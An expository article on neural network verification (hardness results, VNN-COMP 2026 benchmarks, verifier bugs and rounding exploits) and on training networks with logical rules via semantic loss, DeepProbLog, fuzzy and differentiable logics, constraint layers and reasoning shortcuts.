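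For the hardness half, Wurm translates the logic problem 3-SAT into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the problem is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. The network gets an input between 0 and 1 for each variable. Write clip(z) for ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), which cuts z off at 0 and 1. The network represents "xᵢ is true" by clip(2xᵢ − 1) and "xᵢ is false" by clip(1 − 2xᵢ), which are never both positive. For each clause it adds the three relevant values and clips the sum. If there are q clauses with values c₁ to c_q, the output is

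ReLU(c₁ + … + c_q − (q − 1)).

The output reaches 1 only if every clause has the value 1. Each clause then contains at least one literal with a positive value, and making all such literals true satisfies the formula. So the rule "every input in the cube gives an output below 1" holds exactly when the formula has no solution, and a fast verifier could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Whether such a solver exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open, so Wurm's result still applies. Some finer estimates of running time are no longer supported, because they assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT needs exponential time and which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026. Vorobyov and Ilyushin write that a verifier which always reaches an answer must use a search that takes exponential time in the worst case. Branch and bound takes that long on some inputs, but NP-completeness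 doesn't prove that every method must.

The second level of the polynomial hierarchy lies above NP and co-NP. A typical problem there is to decide whether something exists that passes a test on every input, such as a network with at most 50 units that obeys a given set of rules. Checking whether a given network obeys the rules is itself a co-NP problem. Wurm also studies whether any ReLU network can obey a given set of rules. This problem is co-NP-hard, and Wurm leaves open whether it belongs to the second level for M-of-N rules, because nobody has shown that if some network obeys the rules, a reasonably small one does too.

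### What verifiers can handle

These results concern the worst case, and practical networks are often much easier to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on 3,373 queries in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and computes bounds for thousands of subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 queries, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Progress on ACAS Xu has been especially large. Queries at first took seconds to days, and some never finished, but three tools now solve all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each.

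The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
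| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every query about VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but left more than a third of the queries about transformers some 2,000 times smaller unsolved. Transformers contain attention, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. The choice of queries also matters. Some of the VGG16 queries change only a single pixel, while the team that proposed the transformer benchmark removed the queries that a basic method could already prove. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but this result needs caution because the team had also removed nearly all the queries with known counterexamples, which would expose a false proof.

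Verifiers are also starting to handle VNN-LIB 2.0 rules that compare two runs of a network. On 50 monotonicity queries about ACAS Xu, four tools found a counterexample every time.

Frontier language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, far too many for current verifiers. Even GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, is too large for a proof about the whole model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted to prove that simpler networks closely imitate parts of GPT-2 and other open models, but had to work one layer at a time because verifiers don't yet scale to a full model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) obtains guaranteed bounds for the attention in GPT-2's first two layers.

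Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 gigabytes to compute bounds for a network with a single very wide hidden layer, even though its weights take up only 4 gigabytes. Dividing the work between two processors halved the memory needed on each, but made the bounds much looser on deeper networks. A second method reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% without changing the bounds. Both savings are small compared with how much larger frontier models are.

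Text inputs also make verification difficult. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, and a verifier that could only run the model would have to try them all in the worst case. Verification can be possible even with infinitely many inputs, as with ACAS Xu, but those inputs form a simple box. Nobody has an equally simple description of, say, all the polite requests for medical advice.

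The sentence classifiers in the table avoid these problems by leaving the language model out of the verification. A separate model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only a small network that sorts those lists into two classes. The rule covers every list inside a box around those for a sentence and its paraphrases. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

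### What a proof leaves out

Any proof about a network has the same limitation. The bank can prove that its network obeys the revised rule, and the network can still approve the applicant (0.3, 0.9, 0.9), because that applicant's savings don't meet the rule's precondition.

Rounding, which broke the monotonicity of SoftSign, also depends on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. Two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested could be misled this way. A bank therefore shouldn't rely on a verifier's proof about a network from a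 supplier it distrusts. Because these networks were malicious by design, the result doesn't show how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary ones.

Checking the program that actually runs would solve this, but the tools for it are weak. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks involving neural network code, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers were right on 11% of tasks, wrong on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest.

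Verifiers for networks have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues counted eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition that gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once and NeuralSAT 94 times. Agate, a newcomer, did so 955 times because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Anyone can catch a false counterexample by running the network on it. A false proof is much harder to notice, so researchers build test problems with known answers. One benchmark in the competition turns 3-SAT formulas into networks, much as Wurm's proof does. Another, *SoundnessBench*, hides counterexamples where the usual searches are unlikely to find them. Every query in its 2025 version had one, so *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) treats any reported proof as a likely bug. α,β-CROWN's one error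 came on the newer version of this benchmark, which the tool's own team had proposed. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) used problems with known answers to find another bug and several numerical tolerance issues in popular verifiers.

A more lasting remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a small separate program can check it. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that verifiers are usually too complex to be verified, but a checker can be simple enough. Marabou already produces such proofs, although its checker is part of Marabou. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs from every tool. These proofs may be very long. If a rule has a counterexample, there is always a short certificate of that, but unless NP and co-NP are equal, some true rules have no short proof in any format.

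## Rules as a source of supervision in training

A verifier can show that a finished network breaks a rule, but training the network to obey the rule takes more than a true-or-false verdict. It requires a number that changes gradually as the network comes closer to obeying the rule. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the bank added 1 to the loss for every applicant on whom the loan network breaks the lending policy. A tiny change in the weights would hardly ever alter a decision, so this penalty would stay the same and give gradient descent no direction in which to move the weights.

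### The probability that a rule holds

Many classifiers return a probability for each label. If someone drew each label independently with its probability, there would be some probability that the labels satisfied a given rule. In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) define the semantic loss as minus the logarithm of that probability. The probability of satisfying the rule is a sum over every combination of true and false labels that satisfies it. Each combination contributes a product, with a factor p for each true label and 1 − p for each false one, where p is the classifier's probability for that label.

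Take the rule "exactly one of three labels is true" and the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Three combinations satisfy the rule:

- only the first label is true: 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378
- only the second is true: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.108
- only the third is true: 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.028

The total is 0.514, and the loss is −ln 0.514, or about 0.67. Raising the first probability by 0.01 would raise the total by 0.0029. Raising the second or third by the same amount would lower it by 0.0022 or 0.0026, respectively. Gradient descent therefore raises the first probability and lowers the other two, although nobody has specified the correct label. This helps only if the label to which the network gives the highest probability is usually correct, so in practice the network must first be trained on some labelled examples.

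The semantic loss depends only on what a rule means, so two equivalent formulas give the same loss. For a rule that just states one label, it reduces to cross-entropy, the standard loss for labelled data. Xu and colleagues prove that it is the only function, up to a constant factor, that satisfies their full list of such conditions.

The experiments tested the exactly-one rule on image collections with ten classes each. Training used the correct labels for a few images and only the rule for the rest. The table compares the network's test accuracy with that of the same kind of network trained on the labelled images alone.

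| Images | Labels used | Labels only | With semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 78.46% | 98.38% |
| MNIST | all | 99.34% | 99.36% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100 | 69.45% | 86.74% |
| Fashion-MNIST | all | 89.87% | 89.81% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 4,000 | 77.13% | 81.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | all | 90.96% | 90.92% |

The rule helps a lot when labels are scarce but not when they are plentiful, because a network that fits all its training labels already satisfies the rule on them. Much of the gain on MNIST is also possible without logical rules. Xu and colleagues reached 96.27% accuracy with 100 labels using a much older technique that rewards confident predictions. They acknowledge that a rival method without logical rules had since beaten their CIFAR-10 result by 5 points.

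Logic contributes more when the outputs have to fit together. In another experiment, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a four-by-four grid with some edges missing, by deciding which edges belonged to the path. The dataset had 1,600 examples, and the rule required the chosen edges to form a path between the right points. Without the rule, the network got 86% of the individual edges right, but only 7% of its answers were paths between the right points and 5.6% were completely correct. With the semantic loss, 70% were such paths, though the other 30% still broke the rule, and 28.5% were completely correct. The share of correct edges fell slightly, to 83%. Rewarding confidence would probably not have produced this improvement, since a network can be confident about edges that don't form a path.

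Calculating the exact sum can require a lot of computation, since the grid's 24 edges have about 17 million combinations. Xu and colleagues avoid listing them by compiling the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications, which gives the loss and its gradient in time proportional to the circuit's size. But some rules need enormous circuits. If every label has probability ½, the sum is above zero exactly when the rule has a solution, so a general method for computing it would also solve 3-SAT.

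### Learning digits from their sums

Sometimes the labels state a consequence of what the network should recognise. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) trains a digit classifier on pairs of images labelled with the sum of their two digits. The system extends ProbLog, a programming language in which facts have probabilities, by letting a neural network supply some of those probabilities. The program for this task has one rule: the sum of images X and Y is Z if X shows a digit m, Y shows a digit n, and m + n = Z.

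Suppose a pair of images is labelled with the sum of its digits, 1. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and gives the second image probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6. The digits add up to 1 if they are 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.51. This probability is the same kind of sum as in the semantic loss, and the network is again trained to increase it. Raising the second image's probability of being a 1 by 0.01 adds 0.008, whereas raising its probability of being a 0 by the same amount adds only 0.001. The network therefore learns mainly that the second image shows a 1, even though the label gives only the sum of the two digits.

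The semantic loss takes a formula about a fixed list of labels. As *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) points out, DeepProbLog works in first-order logic, where rules have variables, so one rule covers every pair of images. DeepProbLog derives the formula for each training example from the program and compiles it into a circuit.

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) compares DeepProbLog with an ordinary network that takes both digit images as input and outputs one of the 19 possible sums. With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog got 97.2% of test sums right and the ordinary network 93.5%. With 3,000 pairs, the figures were 92.2% and 78.3%. With 300, they were 67.2% and 23.6%, though DeepProbLog's accuracy then varied widely from run to run. DeepProbLog also reused its digit classifier, without further training,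 to add two-digit numbers and got 93.4% of those sums right.

The ordinary network had to learn addition from examples, while DeepProbLog was given it as a rule, so the gap between them shows how much the rule helped on a task that one line of code describes completely. When rules describe a subject less completely, the network will usually have to learn more from data. Even in arithmetic, the rule may not be enough. When the sum was itself an image of a digit, the network satisfied the rule by reading every digit as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0, an error known as a reasoning shortcut.

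### Degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic avoids the sum over combinations. It gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and computes the degree of a compound statement directly from the degrees of its parts. If A has degree a, "not A" usually has degree 1 − a. The table shows the best-known ways to compute "A and B", with a = 0.6 and b = 0.7. The last two columns give the slopes, or how fast the result rises as a or b rises.

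| Logic | "A and B" | Value | Slope in a | Slope in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Product | a × b | 0.42 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

With the Gödel operator, only the less true statement gets a training signal. The product gives both statements a signal, but multiplying many values below 1 can make that signal vanishingly small. Łukasiewicz's version gives both an equal signal as long as their truth values add up to more than 1. If the values were 0.4 and 0.5, the result and its slope would both be 0, and training would stall where the rule is least satisfied.

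These differences grow when a rule begins with "for all", which acts as a long "and" over the training examples. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) prove in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* that, for n examples, the Łukasiewicz version has a nonzero slope for only one in n! of the possible inputs. For ten examples, that is one in 3.6 million. The minimum depends only on the worst example, which may be a genuine exception to the rule, such as a raven covered in red paint when the rule says that all ravens are black. Van Krieken and colleagues recommend adding up the logarithms of the truth values, which gives every example a training signal that is strongest for the least true examples.

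The value of a rule also depends on its wording. The rule "exactly one of three labels is true", again with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, can be written as "at least one is true, and no two are true together". With Łukasiewicz's operators, "at least one" has the value min(0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1, 1) = 1. "Not both" also has the value 1 for every pair, because no two of the numbers add up to more than 1. The rule therefore counts as completely true and gives the network nothing to learn from. The equivalent wording "only the first, or only the second, or only the third" has the value 0.2. Xu and colleagues found this problem when they tried fuzzy operators as an alternative to their loss. One wording of the exactly-one rule always gave 1, and another stayed within 0.01 of it.

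Logic Tensor Networks are the best-known framework of this kind. In *Logic Tensor Networks* (2016), Serafini and d'Avila Garcez represent each object as a list of numbers and each predicate, such as "is a chair", as a function a network can learn that returns a degree of truth. Training makes a whole collection of rules as true as possible. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) describes this as filling in facts that nobody supplied. A later paper with the same main title, *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), applies the framework to classification, regression, clustering and predicting missing links in a network of facts.

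An example from van Krieken and colleagues shows how the filling in works. The rule is that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. The network gives a score of 0.9 to one object in a picture being a chair and 0.95 to a second object being part of it. It scores the second object 0.5 for "cushion" and 0.1 for "armrest". With product operators, the rule is true to degree 0.61. This degree rises most steeply with the score for "cushion", with a slope of 0.77 against 0.43 for "armrest", so the training step mainly raises the "cushion" score. But the slopes for "chair" and "part of" are about −0.4, so the network could also satisfy the rule better by lowering its score for "chair".

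A network can satisfy any rule of the form "if A then B" by making A false. For "ravens are black", the product-based implication has the value 1 − a + ac, where a is the degree to which the network judges an object to be a raven and c the degree to which it judges it to be black. If an object starts at 0.6 for "black" and 0.5 for "raven", gradient descent could raise "black" to 1 but also lower "raven" to 0.3. Because most objects are neither ravens nor black, most of the training signal lowers "raven".

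Van Krieken and colleagues tested how much the choice of operators matters by labelling 1% of MNIST and adding rules such as "if x is a zero and y shows the same digit, then y is a zero". Training on the labels alone gave an accuracy of 95.2%. Of the 14 combinations that took all their operators from one logic, the best, based on the product, reached 96.5%. One fell to 77.7%, and the rest were within half a percentage point of the baseline. The largest gains came from mixing operators of different logics, although such mixtures do not satisfy some of the usual laws of logic.

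### Penalties for violations

The loan network returns a score, not a probability, and its rules are inequalities. DL2 ("Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics") suits such rules because it measures how far an inequality is from being satisfied. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) describes how DL2 translates rules into penalties, where 0 means true and larger values mean worse violations. The requirement x ≤ y becomes the penalty max(x − y, 0), called a hinge. "And" adds the penalties of its parts, and "or" multiplies them, so the product is zero if any part is satisfied.

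Under the bank's original policy, debt of at least 0.9 and income of at most 0.3 imply refusal. The applicant (0.3, 1, 0.9) scores 0.6, which exceeds the limit of 0.25 by 0.35, so the penalty is 0.35. To lower it, gradient descent adjusts the weights in proportion to their effect on the score. Only the first hidden unit, h₁, is on for this applicant. With a step size of 0.1, its weight on income falls from 2 to 1.97, its weight on savings from 1 to 0.9 and its constant from −1 to −1.1. The output's weight on h₁ falls from 1 to 0.94. The applicant's score is now about 0.37 and the penalty 0.12. Another step or two would bring the score below the limit.

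The step also changes other applicants' scores, because they are computed with the same weights. An applicant with income 0.5, savings 0.3 and debt 0.1 scored 0.3 before the step and got the loan. Afterwards the score is 0.15 and the bank refuses, although the policy doesn't concern this applicant. Training therefore combines the penalty with the ordinary loss on labelled data, and someone has to choose how much each counts.

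Training also needs to find the applicants who break the rule. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for rules whose precondition limits each feature to a range, so that the permitted inputs form a box. At each training step, the procedure searches the box for the input with the largest penalty by following the gradient with respect to the input, then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty there. For the bank's policy, the largest penalty in the box is the 0.35 above. On bigger networks the search can miss the worst input, so a penalty of zero at the end of training doesn't prove that the network obeys the rule.

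### Choosing a logic

Ideally, a translation should give "A and A" the same value as "A", and the way terms are grouped in a long "and" shouldn't affect its value. For training, making either part of an "and" truer should always make the whole truer, a property called shadow-lifting. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no translation can have all three properties.

If shadow-lifting means that "and" is strictly increasing in each part, it is incompatible with the first two properties, associativity and idempotence. Let a ∧ b be the value of "A and B". The two properties give a ∧ (a ∧ b) = (a ∧ a) ∧ b = a ∧ b. Since ∧ is strictly increasing in its second part, this requires a ∧ b = b. The same argument from the other side gives a ∧ b = a. Any two statements would then have the same value.

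Gödel's logic lacks shadow-lifting, the product and DL2 lack "A and A equals A", and STL, a logic from control engineering, lacks free grouping. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) proves these and other results in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It also proves that the product and Gödel logics never count a false formula as true, and that DL2 and STL never do so for formulas without negation. Łukasiewicz's logic sometimes does, as in the exactly-one example. The work exposed mistakes in earlier proofs on paper. One had wrongly included Yager's fuzzy logic among the reliable ones, and a published proof about STL had covered only one of two cases. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) adds deduction rules for DL2 and a limiting form of STL, and proves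 that the rules never lead from true statements to false ones.

Such results make the translation from rule to loss more trustworthy, but they haven't been a good guide to performance. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*, trained a classifier of German traffic signs with each of five logics. The rule required the total probability of each group of related signs, such as speed limits, to be either very high or very low. Without the rule, the network classified 56.7% of signs correctly and satisfied the rule 22.2% of the time. Gödel's logic, which lacks shadow-lifting, did best of the five on both measures, but while it raised satisfaction to 99.4%, it lowered accuracy to 34.8%. A network can satisfy this rule by being confident of the wrong group, so high satisfaction is weak evidence that it recognizes traffic signs well.

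A newer comparison reached a different ranking. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, propose a logic whose "and" combines two penalties a and b into

(1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)).

This is a smooth version of the larger of the two penalties, which it approaches as p grows. Both parts always get some training signal. However, "A and A" gets a penalty of a + (log 2)/p, slightly higher than the penalty a for "A" alone.

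The experiment tested whether the verifier Marabou could prove that each trained network satisfied the rule around individual test images. For robustness on MNIST, it succeeded on 46% of images when the network was trained with the new logic, on at most about 10% with DL2, and on none with STL, the four fuzzy logics or no rule. For a second rule, which discouraged confusing clothing with footwear on Fashion-MNIST, the success rates were 97% for the new logic, 31% for DL2 and at most 28% for STL.

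Proof is a much stricter test than looking for violations, and Flinkow and colleagues make a good case for their logic on these tasks. However, only 46% of the images had a proof on average, with a standard deviation of 23 points across training runs. Gödel's logic did best on the traffic signs but produced no proofs on MNIST, so it is probably worth trying several logics on a new task.

### Layers that enforce the rule

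A loss only discourages violations, so an engineer who needs every output to satisfy a rule can build the rule into the network's last layer. Suppose a classifier assigns a label whenever its score exceeds 0.5, and the rule is that every shark is a fish. If the scores are 0.7 for "shark" and 0.4 for "fish", the network assigns "shark" without "fish" and breaks the rule. A final layer that replaces the "fish" score with the larger of the two makes this impossible, whatever the weights are. The layer can also enforce the rule that no shark is a trout by capping the "trout" score at 1 minus the "shark" score.

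*Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) surveys networks of this kind. C-HMCNN enforces hierarchies, such as every shark being a fish. CCN handles more general rules about the labels and can sit on top of any network. Its rules must be stratified, which roughly means that no label depends on its own absence. Both methods train the network together with the layer, so the network can adapt to the corrections. CCN+ is a successor from 2024.

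Semantic probabilistic layers, which Ahmed and colleagues introduced in 2022, work on whole combinations of labels. In the simplest case, the layer gives every combination that breaks the rule a probability of zero and scales up the others so they add up to 1. For the exactly-one example, it divides 0.378, 0.108 and 0.028 by their total of 0.514, which gives 0.74, 0.21 and 0.05. The semantic loss would use the same total to push the network towards obeying the rule, whereas the layer makes the network obey it immediately. However, the layer has to compute the total for every prediction, not only during training, so a rule with a huge circuit requires more computation than it would with the semantic loss.

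The guarantee covers only whether the output satisfies the rule, not whether it is correct. ROAD-R, a dataset of driving scenes, comes with requirements such as "nothing is both a pedestrian and a cyclist" and "no traffic light is both red and green". Suppose a detector gives a traffic light 0.7 for green and 0.6 for red. A layer that caps green at 1 minus red lowers green to 0.4, and the car stops. If the layer instead caps red at 1 minus green, red falls to 0.3 and the car drives on. Both outputs satisfy the requirement, so it can't be used to determine which one matches the actual light. An output that misses a pedestrian altogether may also satisfy every requirement.

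To enforce a rule about inputs, the layer must be able to check the rule's precondition. The bank can easily write such a layer, which caps the score at 0.24 whenever debt is at least 0.9 and income is at most 0.3. The network then obeys the lending policy without any training or verification. Nobody can write the same layer for "if the image shows a pedestrian, slow down", because the layer would have to check whether the image shows a pedestrian.

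### Evidence from harder tasks

It is still unclear how much rules help in practice. MNIST has plenty of labels, and the experiments on it hide most of them to see how well a rule can replace them. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) calls for a proper empirical comparison of the ways to introduce background knowledge through logic. The 2026 comparison with Marabou partly provides this, but it covers only logics that turn a rule into a penalty and leaves out the semantic loss, DeepProbLog and constraint layers. Researchers do apply these methods more widely, and *sLTN* (2026) cites work that uses Logic Tensor Networks for medical images, defect detection and music recommendation. To show that the rules were worth adding, the networks in such work have to outperform an ordinary network that had the same tuning and perhaps a few more labels.

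In language tasks, rules have mostly concerned classification. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe a method by Minervini and Riedel for judging whether one sentence contradicts another. It uses the rule that if the first sentence contradicts the second, the second contradicts the first. The method searches for examples where the model breaks this rule and trains on them, without labeled sentences. Li and Srikumar attach rules to meaningful units inside a network, including its attention layers. Another approach, which *sLTN* cites in work on checking procurement offers, takes predicates from a large language model and combines them in a Logic Tensor Network.

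The probabilistic methods are harder to apply to a model that writes text. The semantic loss requires the total probability of all texts that satisfy the rule, and even short texts are too numerous to enumerate. Unless the rule's structure makes this total easy to compute exactly, training has to estimate it from samples of the model's output.

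## Networks that satisfy a rule without learning what it means

When DeepProbLog learns to recognize digits from their sums, the training labels give only the sum. In general, the network predicts symbols, called concepts, and the rule derives the label from them. If a wrong mapping from images to concepts always leads to the right label, training can't distinguish it from the intended one. Such a mapping, called a reasoning shortcut, satisfies the training rules but gives their symbols the wrong meaning.

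*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Suppose its network reports every pedestrian as a red light. The car still stops whenever it should, so the labels don't reveal the mistake. But an explanation based on the network's concepts would wrongly attribute a stop for a pedestrian to a red light. If an engineer reused the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would then drive on towards the pedestrian. Shortcuts also weaken verification, because a proof that a car slows down whenever a second network recognises a stop sign doesn't guarantee that it slows down for real stop signs if that network learned "stop sign" through a shortcut.

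### The smallest case

The exclusive-or of two binary digits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose a network sees two images, each of a handwritten 0 or 1, and the training labels give only the exclusive-or. If the network reads each image separately, it can map the digits to symbols in four ways.

| Reads 0 as | Reads 1 as | Label for equal digits | Label for different digits | Fits? |
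|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 can still predict the labels correctly, because swapping both digits doesn't change whether they differ. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a network on this task 20 times. It learned to predict the labels every time, but in 11 of the runs it had swapped the digits.

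Adding a third image to each example would leave only the intended reading. The exclusive-or of three digits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, so swapping 0 and 1 in all three always changes the result. More pairs of images wouldn't help, since both readings fit every pair.

### Satisfying a rule by never triggering it

As with the rule about ravens, a network can satisfy "if there is a pedestrian, stop" simply by never reporting a pedestrian.

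In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tested how often networks satisfy a rule without learning what it means. They removed the label from every 6 in the MNIST training data and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 after a half-turn. A network can satisfy this rule by learning what a 6 looks like, or by never classifying a rotated image as a 9. The table shows results for test images of 6.

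| Method | Rotated image not read as 9 | Original read as 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | 100% | 0% |
| NeurASP | 98.8% | 0% |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 77.7% | 92.3% |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% |

Four of the six methods mostly satisfied the rule by avoiding 9s. Takemura and Inoue's method writes the logic program as a matrix in which each network output stands for one logical statement. They credit this direct link for their result, but NeurASP has the same link and never recognised a 6. They conclude that the way training optimises the rule must also matter. Their method did less well when the missing digit was 9, recognising 66% of the 9s compared with 96% for DeepStochLog.

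### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues give an exact way to count shortcuts, assuming that each image determines its true concepts and that the concepts determine the label. Let g be the true concepts and β(g) the label that the rule derives from them. A reading α replaces g with α(g). It fits the training data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g that occurs in the data.

The number of shortcuts is the number of readings that fit, minus one for the intended reading. If two readings fit, any network that mixes them, for example by giving each a probability of one half, also fits.

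The number of readings that fit the labels depends on the rule, the combinations in the data, the loss and the structure of the network. In the exclusive-or example, a network that reads both images together could map each of the four pairs of digits to any of the four pairs of symbols. For each pair of digits, two of the symbol pairs give the right label, so 2⁴ = 16 readings fit, compared with two when the network reads the images separately. Marconato and colleagues tested this on the exclusive-or of three bits and on sums of two digits, with every combination in the training data. Among networks that fitted the labels almost perfectly, between 83% and 100% had learned a shortcut, depending on the method and the task. None had learned one when the same network read each digit separately.

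Gaps in the data create further shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues built a collection of tasks called rsbench to study shortcuts. One of its tasks, MNIST-Half, uses only the digits 0 to 4 and four equations: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two equations fix the readings of 0 and 1. If the network reads a 2 as x, it must read a 3 as 5 − x and a 4 as 6 − x. This works for x = 2, which is the correct reading, and for two shortcuts. With x = 3, the network reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, and with x = 4, it reads them as 4, 1 and 2.

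In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) give this kind of puzzle to a logic solver, which searches for any unintended reading that satisfies all the constraints. An engineer can run this check before training a network. The paper proves that deciding whether the intended reading is the only one that satisfies the constraints is co-NP-complete, as is checking whether a ReLU network satisfies a rule.

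Checking only whether two symbols can be swapped can miss other relabelings that satisfy the rule. Suppose three images must show consecutive digits in the cycle 0, 1, 2, 0. Swapping any two digits breaks the rule, but replacing each digit with the next one in the cycle doesn't.

On rsbench, the solver found one shortcut for the two-digit exclusive-or and two for MNIST-Half. For BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes, it reached its limit of 10,000 shortcuts. That search used only a few made-up examples to represent the driving rules, so the full dataset may allow fewer shortcuts.

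Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, objects to another part of this analysis, which treats two shortcuts as the same failure if one consistent relabelling of symbols turns one into the other. This definition assumes that all concepts share one set of values, which makes little sense when some are colours and others are shapes. On one rsbench task, putting all values in one list made 91% of the pairs of solutions look unrelated, but every pair was related when each attribute had its own relabelling.

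Xu also examined the errors trained networks make in digit arithmetic. Ten networks produced 94 misreadings that still gave the right answer, and in every case the answer was a product of zero. Such a product shows that one digit is 0 but gives no information about the other. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 took the role of 0, all these errors occurred with 7 instead. The number of possible shortcuts is therefore a poor guide to which ones training will produce, but examining the rule can show where to look for them.

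### Why independent probabilities cause false confidence

If two interpretations of the concepts fit equally well, a network should be uncertain between them. Most current methods, including the semantic loss and DeepProbLog, prevent this by treating the concepts as independent and multiplying their probabilities.

Take two images that show different digits, and let p and q be the probabilities that the network gives to each being a 1. The probability of the correct label is

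p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

This equals 1 only if one of p and q is 1 and the other is 0. A network that is certain of the label must therefore be certain of how it reads the digits, whether that reading is right or swapped. If p and q were both ½, each of the four combinations would have probability ¼, and each label would have probability ½.

*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) proves that the independence assumption biases training towards such all-or-nothing solutions. Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, reply that the bias comes from applying the methods improperly. Van Krieken and colleagues answer that the task this reply relies on has no shortcuts. Its label is 0 only when both digits are 1, so the network can learn what a 1 looks like from those pairs and work out the 0s from the other pairs. They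 also prove that a model that assumes independence can express uncertainty between readings only where the label fixes some concepts and leaves the others completely free, as when a rule ignores the second digit.

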